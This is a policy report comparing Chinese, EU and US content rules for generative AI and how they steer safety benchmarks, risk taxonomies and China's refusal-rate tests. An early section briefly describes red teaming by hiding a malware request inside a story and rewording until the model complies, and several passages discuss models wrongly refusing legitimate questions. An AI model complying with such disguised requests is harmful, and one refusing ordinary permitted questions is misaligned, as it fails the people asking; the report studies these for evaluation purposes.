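# How national content rules shape generative AI safety research

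## Content rules, safety research, and how one could steer the other

Governments differ on what generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, may not produce. The difference shows in testing, where a chatbot that declines a political question can pass a Chinese test and lose points in an American one. In China, testers who follow a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), put two sets of questions to a model. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set, which covers risks such as incitement to subvert state power, and at most 5 per cent of the second, which covers topics such as China's system, culture and history. In the United States, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its own test in October 2025. *Defining and evaluating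 political bias in LLMs* counts "political refusals" as one of five forms of bias.

The two tests are not exact opposites, because Chinese testers also mark down a model that refuses too much, and OpenAI penalises only refusals for which its own guidelines give no valid reason (it found these rare in its models). A state body set the Chinese thresholds, whereas OpenAI chose its own. Still, engineers working towards one test will collect different questions and train their models to behave differently from those working towards the other.

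A content rule is a law, standard, court ruling or official condition that says what a generative AI system may not produce, or what its developer must test for. A content rule steers research when it leads researchers to study different harms than they would have studied without it. The main difficulty is making that comparison, because nobody can observe the research that China would have produced without its list of forbidden content.

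### What safety research produces

The best-known product of safety research is the safety benchmark, a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare how models handle harmful or disputed requests. OpenAI's test, for example, has a question on each of 100 topics, worded five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model grades the answers from 0 to 1. Red teaming is a less orderly method, in which people deliberately try to make a model produce forbidden or harmful output to find its weaknesses. A red teamer might put a request for working malware inside a short story and keep rewording it until the model complies.

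Developers use such findings in safety training, which changes how the model itself responds, for instance by training it further on answers that human annotators have labelled for safety. They can also add a filter model, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed, to stop a request for bomb-making instructions, for example, before it reaches the chatbot. A developer may also publish a system card, which reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 printed answers from an early version beside those from the released version.

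Somebody has to decide which outputs count as harmful before any of this can start. They often record that decision in a risk list, a numbered set of harm categories used to sort test questions, labels or prohibitions. The Chinese standard lists 31 risks, and its main measure, the qualified rate, is the share of sampled outputs that contain none of them. If a harm isn't on a team's list, the team doesn't write questions about it or score it, and a model can get worse at handling it without anyone on the team noticing. Testers make a similar decision about refusals. When a model declines to answer, the refusal is wrongful if the tester thinks the model should have answered, and the Chinese and American testers would not always agree on which refusals are wrongful.

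### Three legal regimes

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the law forbids | A broad range, including political content | Few under the AI Act itself; more under other EU law and national law | Few, mostly under narrow criminal laws |
| Duties on developers | Security assessment and filing for services that can influence public opinion | Documentation and a copyright policy; evaluation and risk mitigation for the most capable models | No general content test in federal law |
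| Main pressure | Loss of access to the market | Fines, restriction or recall of a model | Lawsuits, purchasing conditions, companies' own policies |

In China, the binding text is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 bars content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or promotes obscenity. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property, reputation and privacy. Article 17 requires any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and complete a filing, which is the registration with regulators required before launch.

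The 31-item list is not clearly mandatory. One catalogue, which gives the standard a slightly different English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), classes it as "recommended", and the list itself is in an appendix marked "for reference". But the standard's introduction ties it to filing, so a company that wants to launch has good reason to treat it as mandatory. In their note to the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

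The EU regulates the developer more than the output. Its AI Act bans few kinds of content directly. The clearest examples are sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the prohibitions. CSAM includes AI-generated material where the law covers it. Sexual deepfakes belong to the wider category of non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent.

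Beyond these bans, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists obligations for every provider of a general-purpose model, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and mitigate that risk. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* includes a definition of systemic risk broad enough to cover negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't specify particular outputs, so whoever writes the tests largely decides what to measure. The EU's *Digital Services Act*, which regulates online platforms, defines illegal content by reference to other EU law and the law of any member state, so a statement can be illegal in one member state and legal in another.

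In the United States, the First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Under the demanding version of the legal test, as the advocacy group FIRE states it, a restriction on expressive uses of AI must serve a compelling purpose, be narrowly tailored, and limit as little expression as possible. Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech at all is disputed. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) focuses on people, since a limit on AI may burden human speakers and writers, or human readers and listeners. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) disagrees and places the outputs in categories that get less protection. The courts have not resolved the question. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026), which takes the view that many chatbot outputs are protected, reports that the first court to face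 the question was "not prepared" to call a language model's output speech, and that the parties then settled.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that licensing models and classifying research would remain possible even on a generous reading of the First Amendment. But a federal list of political statements that chatbots must not make would be very hard to defend in court unless Salib's view prevailed. The pressure on American developers therefore comes from other sources. Criminal law covers narrow classes of material such as CSAM. Older law also still applies, and Brookings' *Constitutional constraints on regulating artificial intelligence* gives the example of defamation. Developers may also use their own usage policies to forbid content that Congress could not ban, because the First Amendment binds only the government.

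### Six routes from a rule to a research agenda

No rule in the three regimes directly orders a university laboratory to study a given harm. Article 2 of China's Interim Measures exempts institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The EU AI Act similarly excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. If content rules steer researchers who are not building a product, they must do so indirectly, which could happen in at least six ways.

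The most direct way content rules could steer safety research is by tying market access to a test. A company that cannot launch without passing needs test questions, labelled examples and filter models that match the official list, and it will hire or fund people who can supply them. The market is large, with 1,245 generative AI services filed by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in September and October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of completed filings. Another 955 applications, which run on models that have already filed, had registered with local offices.

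Fines and liability apply after a model is launched. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, says that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The pressure may be gentler in practice than these figures suggest, because the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice". In the United States the threat comes mostly from plaintiffs, which ought to favour research on harms with an identifiable victim. Copyright is the obvious candidate, because a publisher suing a developer wants evidence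 of memorisation (a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data closely or word for word), while the developer wants evidence that it seldom happens.

Government purchasing matters most where the state cannot lawfully ban a model's output. An agency can still decline to buy the model because of that output, so a vendor who wants the contract needs a way to demonstrate compliance, which creates work for benchmark developers. The US government has taken this route with a purchasing memo on political neutrality.

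Public research funding directly influences what researchers study. A funding body that invites proposals on one harm will get proposals on that harm, and one that cancels grants on a topic may drive researchers out of it. Official encouragement alone is weaker. China's Interim Measures, for example, encourage companies and universities to coordinate on risk prevention, but that provision provides no funding. Evidence that funding steers research has to come from the grants.

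Criminal law can prevent safety research. The most straightforward test of whether an image model will produce CSAM involves producing it, which is a crime in many places whatever the motive. The EU's new prohibition makes an exception where national law offers a "without right" defence, so how much testing is lawful may vary between member states. As a result, there could be fewer published tests for CSAM than for political bias, even though nearly everyone agrees that CSAM is a grave harm.

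The remaining route is through people who write both rules and benchmarks. The Chinese standard names 41 drafting organisations, including eight universities (among them Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan), companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. If one of these universities publishes a benchmark whose categories match the standard's, its researchers may have taken the categories from the standard, or they may have added categories they already used to the standard.

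### Telling steering from coincidence

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. If work on a harm was rare before a rule named it and common soon afterwards, the rule is a possible cause. But a rule seldom has a single start date. The Chinese standard took effect in November 2025, but regulators issued it in April, a draft dates from May 2024, and the standard builds on a technical document from February 2024. A laboratory that adopted the list in the summer of 2024 acted before or after the rule, depending on which date one uses. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes offers little evidence from timing so far, since Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives its date of application as 2 December 2026.

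Borrowed vocabulary is stronger evidence of influence. The Chinese list has separate entries for discrimination by regional origin, by occupation and by health. If a benchmark has the same entries in the same order, they almost certainly came from the list or something close to it. But this does not prove that the research changed, because a group that has studied biased answers for years can rename its categories to suit a regulator and continue the same work.

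Regional differences offer another test, and there is some data on them, though it covers companies' rules for their users, not research. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sorted the risks in eight government policies and in 16 policies from nine AI developers. Four categories appeared only in the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese firms: offensive language, disrupting social order, unfair market practices and fraudulent schemes. The paper suggests that the firms may have been adapting to regional regulation. That seems right for disrupting social order, which includes subverting state authority, but it is less convincing for fraud, since fraud is a concern outside China too.

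Cases where a rule was issued and nothing followed deserve the most attention, and the same paper found one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 warned against AI that disempowers workers, for instance through undue surveillance, but none of the 16 company policies addressed this. That is evidence against any simple theory that naming a harm in an official document is enough to make companies address it. It is weaker evidence against steering by enforceable rules, because the order mostly instructed federal agencies, and worsening someone's job is not an output that a chatbot can refuse to produce.

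Even where a rule and a body of research appear together, something else, such as an incident, may have caused both. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes how claims of discrimination in automated hiring and the misuse of facial recognition moved the debate on AI governance from broad principles towards firmer rules. Researchers read the same news as legislators and would probably have studied these problems even without the rules.

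A model's capabilities also matter. In the 2024 comparison, only Stability AI, which makes image generators, had a policy that singled out non-consensual nudity, and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* attributes this to the firm's products. If that is right, research on sexual deepfakes would have grown as image models improved, even without a ban.

The effects of language on research can easily be mistaken for the effects of law. OpenAI began its bias test with American English and took many of its topics from the platforms of the main US parties. A team in Shanghai would naturally begin with Chinese and with the arguments its members know. OpenAI reports early signs that the forms of bias in its test hold across regions, but that finding does not show which questions a Chinese team would have asked. A Chinese-language benchmark from Singapore or Taiwan would make a useful comparison,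 because its developers would share much of the language but would not work under the mainland's rules.

Researchers also have their own interests and tend to build on each other's work. According to the AIR paper, academic benchmarks draw mainly on earlier literature and often omit the latest government frameworks. If that is still true, many benchmarks will keep measuring familiar harms whatever governments do, and a category that entered the literature because of a rule could stay there long after the rule is repealed.

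## How laws become lists of harms

Before a legal rule can shape a benchmark, somebody has to turn its text into categories narrow enough to write test questions for. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is a useful example because it explains each step of a conversion done by hand. It derives 314 separate risks from a line-by-line reading of the eight government and 16 company policies. The taxonomy describes the rules of mid-2024, which all three governments have since changed. But later teams have automated much the same procedure, and the problems visible in the manual version recur in theirs.

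### Coding the policies

The researchers looked for government policies that placed at least some binding restrictions on generative AI. They chose the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, along with President Biden's executive order and five Chinese documents, including the Interim Measures and an early version of the standard with 31 risks. They also used companies' acceptable use policies, which tell users what they must not do with a model. They left out Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, whose policies they found too general. They also left out the documents that guide a firm's decision whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities, for example in biology.

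One of the researchers' examples shows how they coded the policies. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for Gemma, its family of downloadable models, prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession and mentioned accountants as well as lawyers, doctors and financial professionals. The researchers recorded legal, medical and financial advice as risks common to both policies, and accounting as one that only Google named. They put all of these in a mid-level category, "advice in heavily regulated industries", within a wider group, "operational misuses". The taxonomy has four broad areas, 16 groups, 45 mid-level categories and 314 specific risks. The researchers used no language models for this work, because a model might have invented entries.

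The taxonomy's total of 314 specific risks depends heavily on how the researchers counted. For discrimination, they listed 20 protected characteristics, from race to pregnancy status, and paired each one with every discriminatory activity they had found, which produced 60 risks. The same procedure produced 72 risks for privacy. Together these make up 42 per cent of the taxonomy. A benchmark with the same number of questions for every specific risk would therefore have over two fifths of its questions on privacy and discrimination, regardless of how much priority governments gave to either.

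### Where the regions differed

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies in AIR 2024 | AI Act, GDPR | Executive order of October 2023 | Five, including the Interim Measures |
| Mid-level categories | 23, against 7 with binding AI Act duties | 20 or 16 | 23 |
| Peculiar to the region | Exploiting vulnerable groups | Harm to workers | Disrupting social order; damage to honour |
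| Change since 2024 | Amended in 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | New national standard in 2025 |

These counts are less exact than they look. For the United States, AIR 2024 gives 20 categories in a figure caption and 16 in the text. It also says that seven categories are common to all three regions, but then names ten. A difference of three or four categories between two regions is therefore too small to rely on.

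The EU total of 23 categories includes some drawn from recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims. The researchers found only seven categories with mandatory requirements under the AI Act, though that count leaves out the GDPR, which is also binding. A test developer who treated all 23 as legal duties could test for harms that legislators mentioned but did not require anyone to prevent.

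The ten shared categories are automated decision-making, unsafe autonomous operation, advice in regulated industries, unfair market practices, misrepresentation, violations of specific rights, two kinds of privacy risk, discrimination, and other crimes. None of them comes from the taxonomy's "content safety" area, which covers violence, hate, sexual content, harm to children and self-harm. Much of the law on child sexual abuse material is in general criminal codes, which the researchers did not categorize, so the absence of such material from the list does not show that the three governments disagree about it. The overlap is only between policies on AI and data, so readers can infer little from it about what is illegal in all three places.

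China's distinctive category, disrupting social order, includes damaging state interests. The Interim Measures were also the only rules to name damage to "dignity, honor and reputation". The researchers found four risks to workers in the American order that were in no other government policy: weaker rights, worse jobs, undue surveillance and harmful disruption of the labour force.

A rule peculiar to the EU shows how assigning a law to a category of harm can change its apparent meaning. The AI Act restricts systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The researchers filed this under "perpetuating harmful beliefs", in the group for hate and toxicity. But a sales bot that pressures a confused elderly customer could exploit a vulnerability without expressing any belief about old people. A tester who worked from the category's name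 would probably write prompts asking for stereotypes, and would miss the sales bot.

### What companies forbade

The company policies can show whether official categories had reached developers. Every policy prohibited privacy violations, misuse of sensitive data, harassment and other crimes, but the policies varied considerably on other harms. The researchers grouped the 16 documents into 13 sets, and only seven sets addressed violations of specific rights such as intellectual property. Baidu's policy was the only one that did not mention child sexual abuse content. A firm may still prohibit a harm that its policy doesn't list. Mistral, a French developer, listed no societal risks and relied on a broad ban on illegal content.

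DeepSeek and Baidu were the only firms to prohibit several things that Chinese rules target. The researchers also compared these two firms' policies with the 20 categories in the Interim Measures, and each firm covered more than 90 per cent of them. The exceptions were unsafe autonomous operation and advice in regulated industries, where the firms instead told users to bear the risks.

This fits the idea that Chinese law shaped the policies, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, unfair market practices were among the ten categories common to all three regions, yet only the Chinese firms in the sample prohibited them. Something besides the official texts, perhaps enforcement, must explain that difference. Second, the researchers compared only the two Chinese firms' policies with the Chinese list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70 per cent of all 45 categories,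 so their policies might also have matched much of that list.

DeepSeek's own documents allow a somewhat better comparison. Its platform rules covered nearly all of the 17 content safety categories, while the licence for its downloadable model covered only five in detail. This is the pattern we would expect if China's Interim Measures had shaped the platform rules, because the Measures apply to services offered to the public. But Meta's licence was more detailed than its platform terms, and Google's two policies covered the same risks, so firms evidently have other reasons for writing long or short policies.

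Some regional differences appear only in the most detailed categories. Mistral prohibited the denial of major violent events such as the Holocaust, while DeepSeek and Baidu prohibited whitewashing wars of aggression. Both prohibitions belong to the mid-level category "celebrating suffering", so they would look the same in a comparison at that level.

Together, the companies also prohibited more kinds of harm than the governments did. The researchers give the example of promoting self-harm, which company policies and academic work addressed but government policies were too general to capture. Research on that harm, at least, probably did not originate in AI regulation.

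### From categories to test questions

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng et al.) turned the taxonomy into 5,694 prompts, about 18 for each specific risk, which people curated and audited for quality. It also compared leading safety benchmarks with the taxonomy and found that they covered at most 32 of the 45 mid-level categories (71 per cent). The benchmarks did not address discrimination, non-consensual intimate imagery, or automated decisions in high-risk parts of the economy.

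All three governments had named discrimination, yet the benchmarks in the comparison omitted it. This is evidence against the idea that national rules strongly steered research, at least up to 2024. But the result depends on which benchmarks are included. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that tests of demographic bias were common. So researchers were studying discrimination, even if the best-known general benchmarks left it out.

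A list of prohibited content also gives no indication of how often people ask for it. Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIR refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They multiply the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

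The model refused 97.8 per cent of the self-harm prompts. Self-harm requests made up about 5 in every 10,000 queries, so the estimated exposure is roughly 1 in 100,000. The model refused 80.6 per cent of prompts about violence and extremism and 84.8 per cent of those about sexual content. The published exposure figures for these two categories follow from the formula only if their prevalence figures are swapped, so the table probably contains an error. Under either correction, the higher of the two exposures is about 800 to 1,000 times the figure for self-harm, although the refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

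### A negotiated list

MLCommons, a non-profit known for benchmarks of computing speed, built its list by agreement among researchers and companies. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how a small group drafted 13 hazard categories over ten weeks, with comments from a larger working group. The drafters interviewed 12 civil society experts and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies. They gave priority to categories of harm that countries widely recognised as illegal or that posed especially serious risks to society or individuals. They worked from international norms rather than each country's laws. The category of sex-related crimes therefore excludes obtaining pornography made by consenting adults.

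Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, present the first full version, with 12 hazards:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Non-physical:** intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate, and privacy.
- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice, which covers elections, finance, health and law.

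The working group was open to anyone and decided by consensus, though most participants were researchers and engineers. The paper's contributors include staff of Nvidia, Meta and Google, and one person from the European Commission's AI Office. Each hazard gets 1,000 prompts in the official test, so splitting a hazard into more subcategories doesn't give it more weight. Users of the standard can leave out contextual hazards where they don't apply. An adult entertainment service, for example, could drop the sexual content hazard.

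Because its makers sought common ground, the list covers little political speech. It has no category for subversion or social order, and a chatbot may demean people for their political affiliation without breaching the hate rule. To count as defamation, a statement must be verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Ghosh and colleagues apply the same policies in every language, and MLCommons now offers the test in Chinese as well as English and French. A good grade on the Chinese version would therefore be weak evidence that a model's filing in China would succeed.

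AILuminate leaves out discrimination too, but for a technical reason. The benchmark scores one prompt and one response at a time, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that it excludes hazards such as bias because assessing them requires longer context or repeated interactions. This difference between AILuminate and AIR 2024 is therefore not due to law.

### What a new coding would change

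*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) recounts that the Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so coders who repeated the work now would need a different American source. Dropping the order would remove the four risks to workers from the American column, and using the federal purchasing memo on political neutrality in its place would add political bias as a risk.

If the AIR 2024 comparison were updated, the EU would have more binding categories, because the 2026 amendments prohibit sexual deepfakes and CSAM, both in the content safety area. The Chinese column would probably change least, since GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that replaced the 2024 document, also lists 31 risks. Company policies would also need to be recoded. OpenAI had already dropped its prohibitions on depicting violence and on military uses between the two policy versions that AIR 2024 compared.

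Later projects cover more documents, mostly by having language models read them. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to extract rules from 17 official sources in 13 jurisdictions. The model read each article separately and listed its prohibitions, then merged overlapping rules and grouped them into categories. The team generated test questions from the rules, had five language models label each question, and kept only those on which at least four models agreed. Human annotators agreed with the final labels 81.6 per cent of the time.

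The grouping was inconsistent across languages. The EU AI Act was the only source for both Italian and Spanish, and its legal content is the same in each language, yet the Italian list has 13 categories and 45 rules while the Spanish list has nine categories and 40 rules. Zhao and colleagues reran the extraction five times in each of five languages, and two other models judged that nearly all the categories and rules kept their meaning. But that test compared only repeated runs within a language, so it could not detect differences between languages.

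BabelSafe also treats a law about developers as a law about outputs. Many of the European rules concern market approval, registration or human oversight. The team turned such duties into written scenarios, such as a request to conceal a required AI label, and tested whether a filter model could spot the violation. A good score shows that the filter recognises a described breach, not that its developer complies with the Act. The American sources still include Biden's revoked order, though the team says that its sources are policy settings for evaluation and that not all of them are currently binding.

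Other researchers have built benchmarks from the law of one region. *Safety Compliance* (2025) uses the AI Act and the GDPR as its list of harms, and *SafeLawBench* (2025) relies mainly on the law of mainland China and Hong Kong. The first team says it wanted a comprehensive taxonomy, and the second says it wanted an objective standard for safety. Neither reason has much to do with passing an official test. Law can influence research by providing a ready-made list of harms, even when nobody has to comply with it.

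The largest comparison covers far more documents but is a poor substitute for a new version of AIR 2024. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted a method for sorting more than 950 documents by risk in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, and CSET's April 2026 update brought the total to over 1,000. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the documents after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The best-covered risks in the pilot were governance failure, security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency. A tester could find few of these by asking a chatbot for forbidden content.

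The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project with CSET, warns that most of the documents are U.S. federal documents in English, and that the model tends to overestimate how many risks they cover. The collection also typically omits general laws that affect AI, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). Like AIR 2024, it will therefore miss many of the criminal and copyright laws that apply to a model's output.

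## China's pre-release test for generative AI services

Researchers built the taxonomies described so far from existing laws. In China, a state standards committee turned the law into a taxonomy itself and added question quotas and pass marks. The resulting national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 risks and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

### From the Interim Measures to the standard

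The Interim Measures, which the Chinese central government issued in July 2023, were milder than their April draft. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the draft would have required providers to apply for a security assessment before launching a public service. The final text limits this duty to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for instance by further training), and report it to the authorities. If a provider refuses to make corrections, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service.

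The Measures did not explain how to carry out the assessment. In February 2024 the standards committee, TC260, published a technical document that did. The policy newsletter Geopolitechs notes in *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* that the document had no legal force, but that regulators relied on it because it was the only official text with any detail on the assessment. The document told companies to run its assessment and submit the report when they filed, as an extract in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* shows. It also barred companies from building public services on other firms' unregistered foundation models (large general-purpose models). Geopolitechs expected this to hurt Chinese start-ups that used Meta's Llama 2. The 2025 standard has no such clause.

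### The 31 risks

The standard's five groups of risks match the five clauses of Article 4 of the Interim Measures, in order. Eight risks concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to subvert state power, "harming the national image", promoting ethnic hatred and spreading "false and harmful information". Nine concern discrimination, with separate entries for characteristics such as beliefs, gender and age. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets. Seven concern other people's rights, including their privacy, likeness, reputation and health. The remaining two apply to specialised services such as medical information or psychological counselling, and cover answers that are grossly inaccurate or that "cannot help the user".

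Some entries are much broader than others. Age discrimination has its own entry, but violence, obscenity and pornography share one. Four of the five groups end with a catch-all such as "other types of discriminatory content". The list has no separate entry for CSAM, for help with biological weapons, or for a model that escapes human control. A tester could put CSAM under obscenity and biological weapons under terrorism or national security, but a company could also meet its quotas without writing any questions on either. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that regulators could extend the existing system of assessment and monitoring to more severe threats.

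### What the company prepares

Most of the testing material comes from the company itself. It must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and update it every week. The category minimums add up to only 2,500 keywords, so the company chooses most of the library. The company also needs filter models that cover all 31 risks.

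Companies use the same tools to clean their training data. They may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, staff check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. Companies also run an automated check on at least 10 per cent of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must be clean.

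To test the model's answers, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it monthly. It tests refusals with two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and has to cover only core values and discrimination. The other contains questions the model should answer, with at least 20 on each of 13 topics. Nine of the topics are about China: its system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs". The other four are gender, age, occupation and health.

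The two refusal banks overlap in subject matter, which makes the test harder to pass by blocking whole topics. If a developer blocks every question that names a revolutionary martyr, the model will refuse both insults to the martyr and a schoolchild's request for a biography. Under the standard's general rule, a model should refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and should answer everything else. Developers therefore have a reason to study wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers.

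### How testers score the model

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the main question bank and judge the model's answers by hand. They then draw at least 1,000 for automated scoring. In each sample, at least 90 per cent of the answers must pass. To test refusals, they draw at least 300 questions from each of the two smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

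News reports sometimes confuse these tests. For example, 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) reports that the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of 2,000 questions. The figure of 2,000 is for the main bank, where a harmless answer counts as much as a refusal.

The qualified rate is an average over all the risks, so it can hide a complete failure on one of them. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on each core-values risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 on each. A model could fail every question on subversion, national security and separatism and still score about 92.5 per cent if it made no other mistakes. Officials run their own tests and would probably catch such a model, but a weakness in a less political area could more easily go unnoticed. If the bank has only the minimum of 20 questions on intellectual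 property, a model that failed them all would lose about one percentage point. Assessors separately check whether a service handles infringement "effectively", but that check has no numerical pass mark.

A company can also train its model on the same questions it uses to test it. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but does not require different questions for the test. A high score may therefore show only that the model has learned to handle the company's own questions.

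### How the quotas divide attention

| Risk group | Entries | Minimum questions per entry | Minimum total | Share of minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 | 35% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 40% |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 | 9% |
| Rights of others | 7 | 20 | 140 | 12% |
| Specialised services | 2 | 20 | 40 | 4% |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 | 100% |

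Of the 1,130 required questions, 850 (75 per cent) cover core values and discrimination. Only 50 cover violence, obscenity and pornography combined, and 20 cover intellectual property, less than 2 per cent of the total. These proportions depend on how the drafters divided the list. If they had split violence, obscenity and pornography into three entries, the minimum for these subjects would have been 150.

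The test requires more questions on discrimination than on core values, although it is best known for political censorship. The three most plainly political entries, on subversion, national security and separatism, together need only 150 questions, or 13 per cent of the required minimum of 1,130. A company can distribute the other 870 questions in a 2,000-question bank as it likes, so core values and discrimination could together make up anywhere from 43 to 86 per cent of the bank.

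Companies seem to give politics much more weight than the quotas require. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that the regulator required between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the minimum in the 2025 standard. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The standard's quotas for questions the model should decline require only 60 of 340, or 18 per cent, to come from the three most political entries. If the newspaper's sources were right, officials' requests are a better guide than the published quotas to what the test rewards.

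### Passing or failing by chance

A sample of 300 questions is small for a limit of 5 per cent. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 4 per cent of legitimate questions, so that it is within the limit. It will refuse 12 of the 300 on average, but the number will vary from one sample to the next, and the model fails if it refuses more than 15. If X is the number of refusals and the questions are independent, then

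P(X ≥ 16) ≈ 0.15, where X ~ Binomial(300, 0.04)

The model therefore fails about 15 per cent of the time. A model that refuses 96 per cent of the questions it should refuse also fails about 15 per cent of the time. So a model that is one percentage point inside both limits will fail at least one of the tests in about 28 per cent of attempts.

A model that should fail can also pass by chance. For example, one that wrongly refuses 6 per cent of legitimate questions will pass this part of the test more than a quarter of the time. The standard does not limit how often a company may repeat its own assessment, so it could keep drawing new samples until the model passes.

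A cautious developer will aim well inside the limits. If a model's true rate of wrongful refusals is 3 per cent, its chance of failing falls to about 2 per cent. Testers could also use more than the minimum of 300 questions. With 3,000 questions, the model that wrongly refuses 4 per cent would fail less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Who wrote the test

Many of the 41 drafting organisations build models or do research themselves. The main ones are:

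| Type | Drafting organisations |
|---|---|
| Universities | Beihang, China University of Political Science and Law, Fudan, Henan University of Science and Technology, Peking, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tsinghua, Zhejiang |
| Research institutes | Institute of Automation and Institute of Software (both Chinese Academy of Sciences), Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, Zhongguancun Laboratory |
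| Companies that build models | 01.AI, Alibaba Cloud, Ant, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud, iFlytek, MiniMax, ModelBest |
| State bodies | China Electronics Standardization Institute, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT/CC), State Information Center, Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security |

Researchers at several of these universities have published safety benchmarks, some built on the official list. Fudan, Tsinghua, Zhejiang and Shanghai Jiao Tong also helped draft the February 2024 document, according to CSET's translation, so their researchers could have known the categories before it was published. DeepSeek and Peking University are listed as drafters only for the 2025 standard, and the model developers Zhipu AI, Baichuan and SenseTime only for the 2024 document.

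The companies also had an interest in a test they could pass, which may help explain the fairly low pass mark of 90 per cent for outputs. The published text does not record who argued for what.

### How filing works in practice

The most detailed account of filing is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Companies usually went through two procedures. The first was an algorithm registration that dated from earlier rules and was largely a formality. The second was a much harder filing for large models, required for public-facing products, including typical chatbots and image generators.

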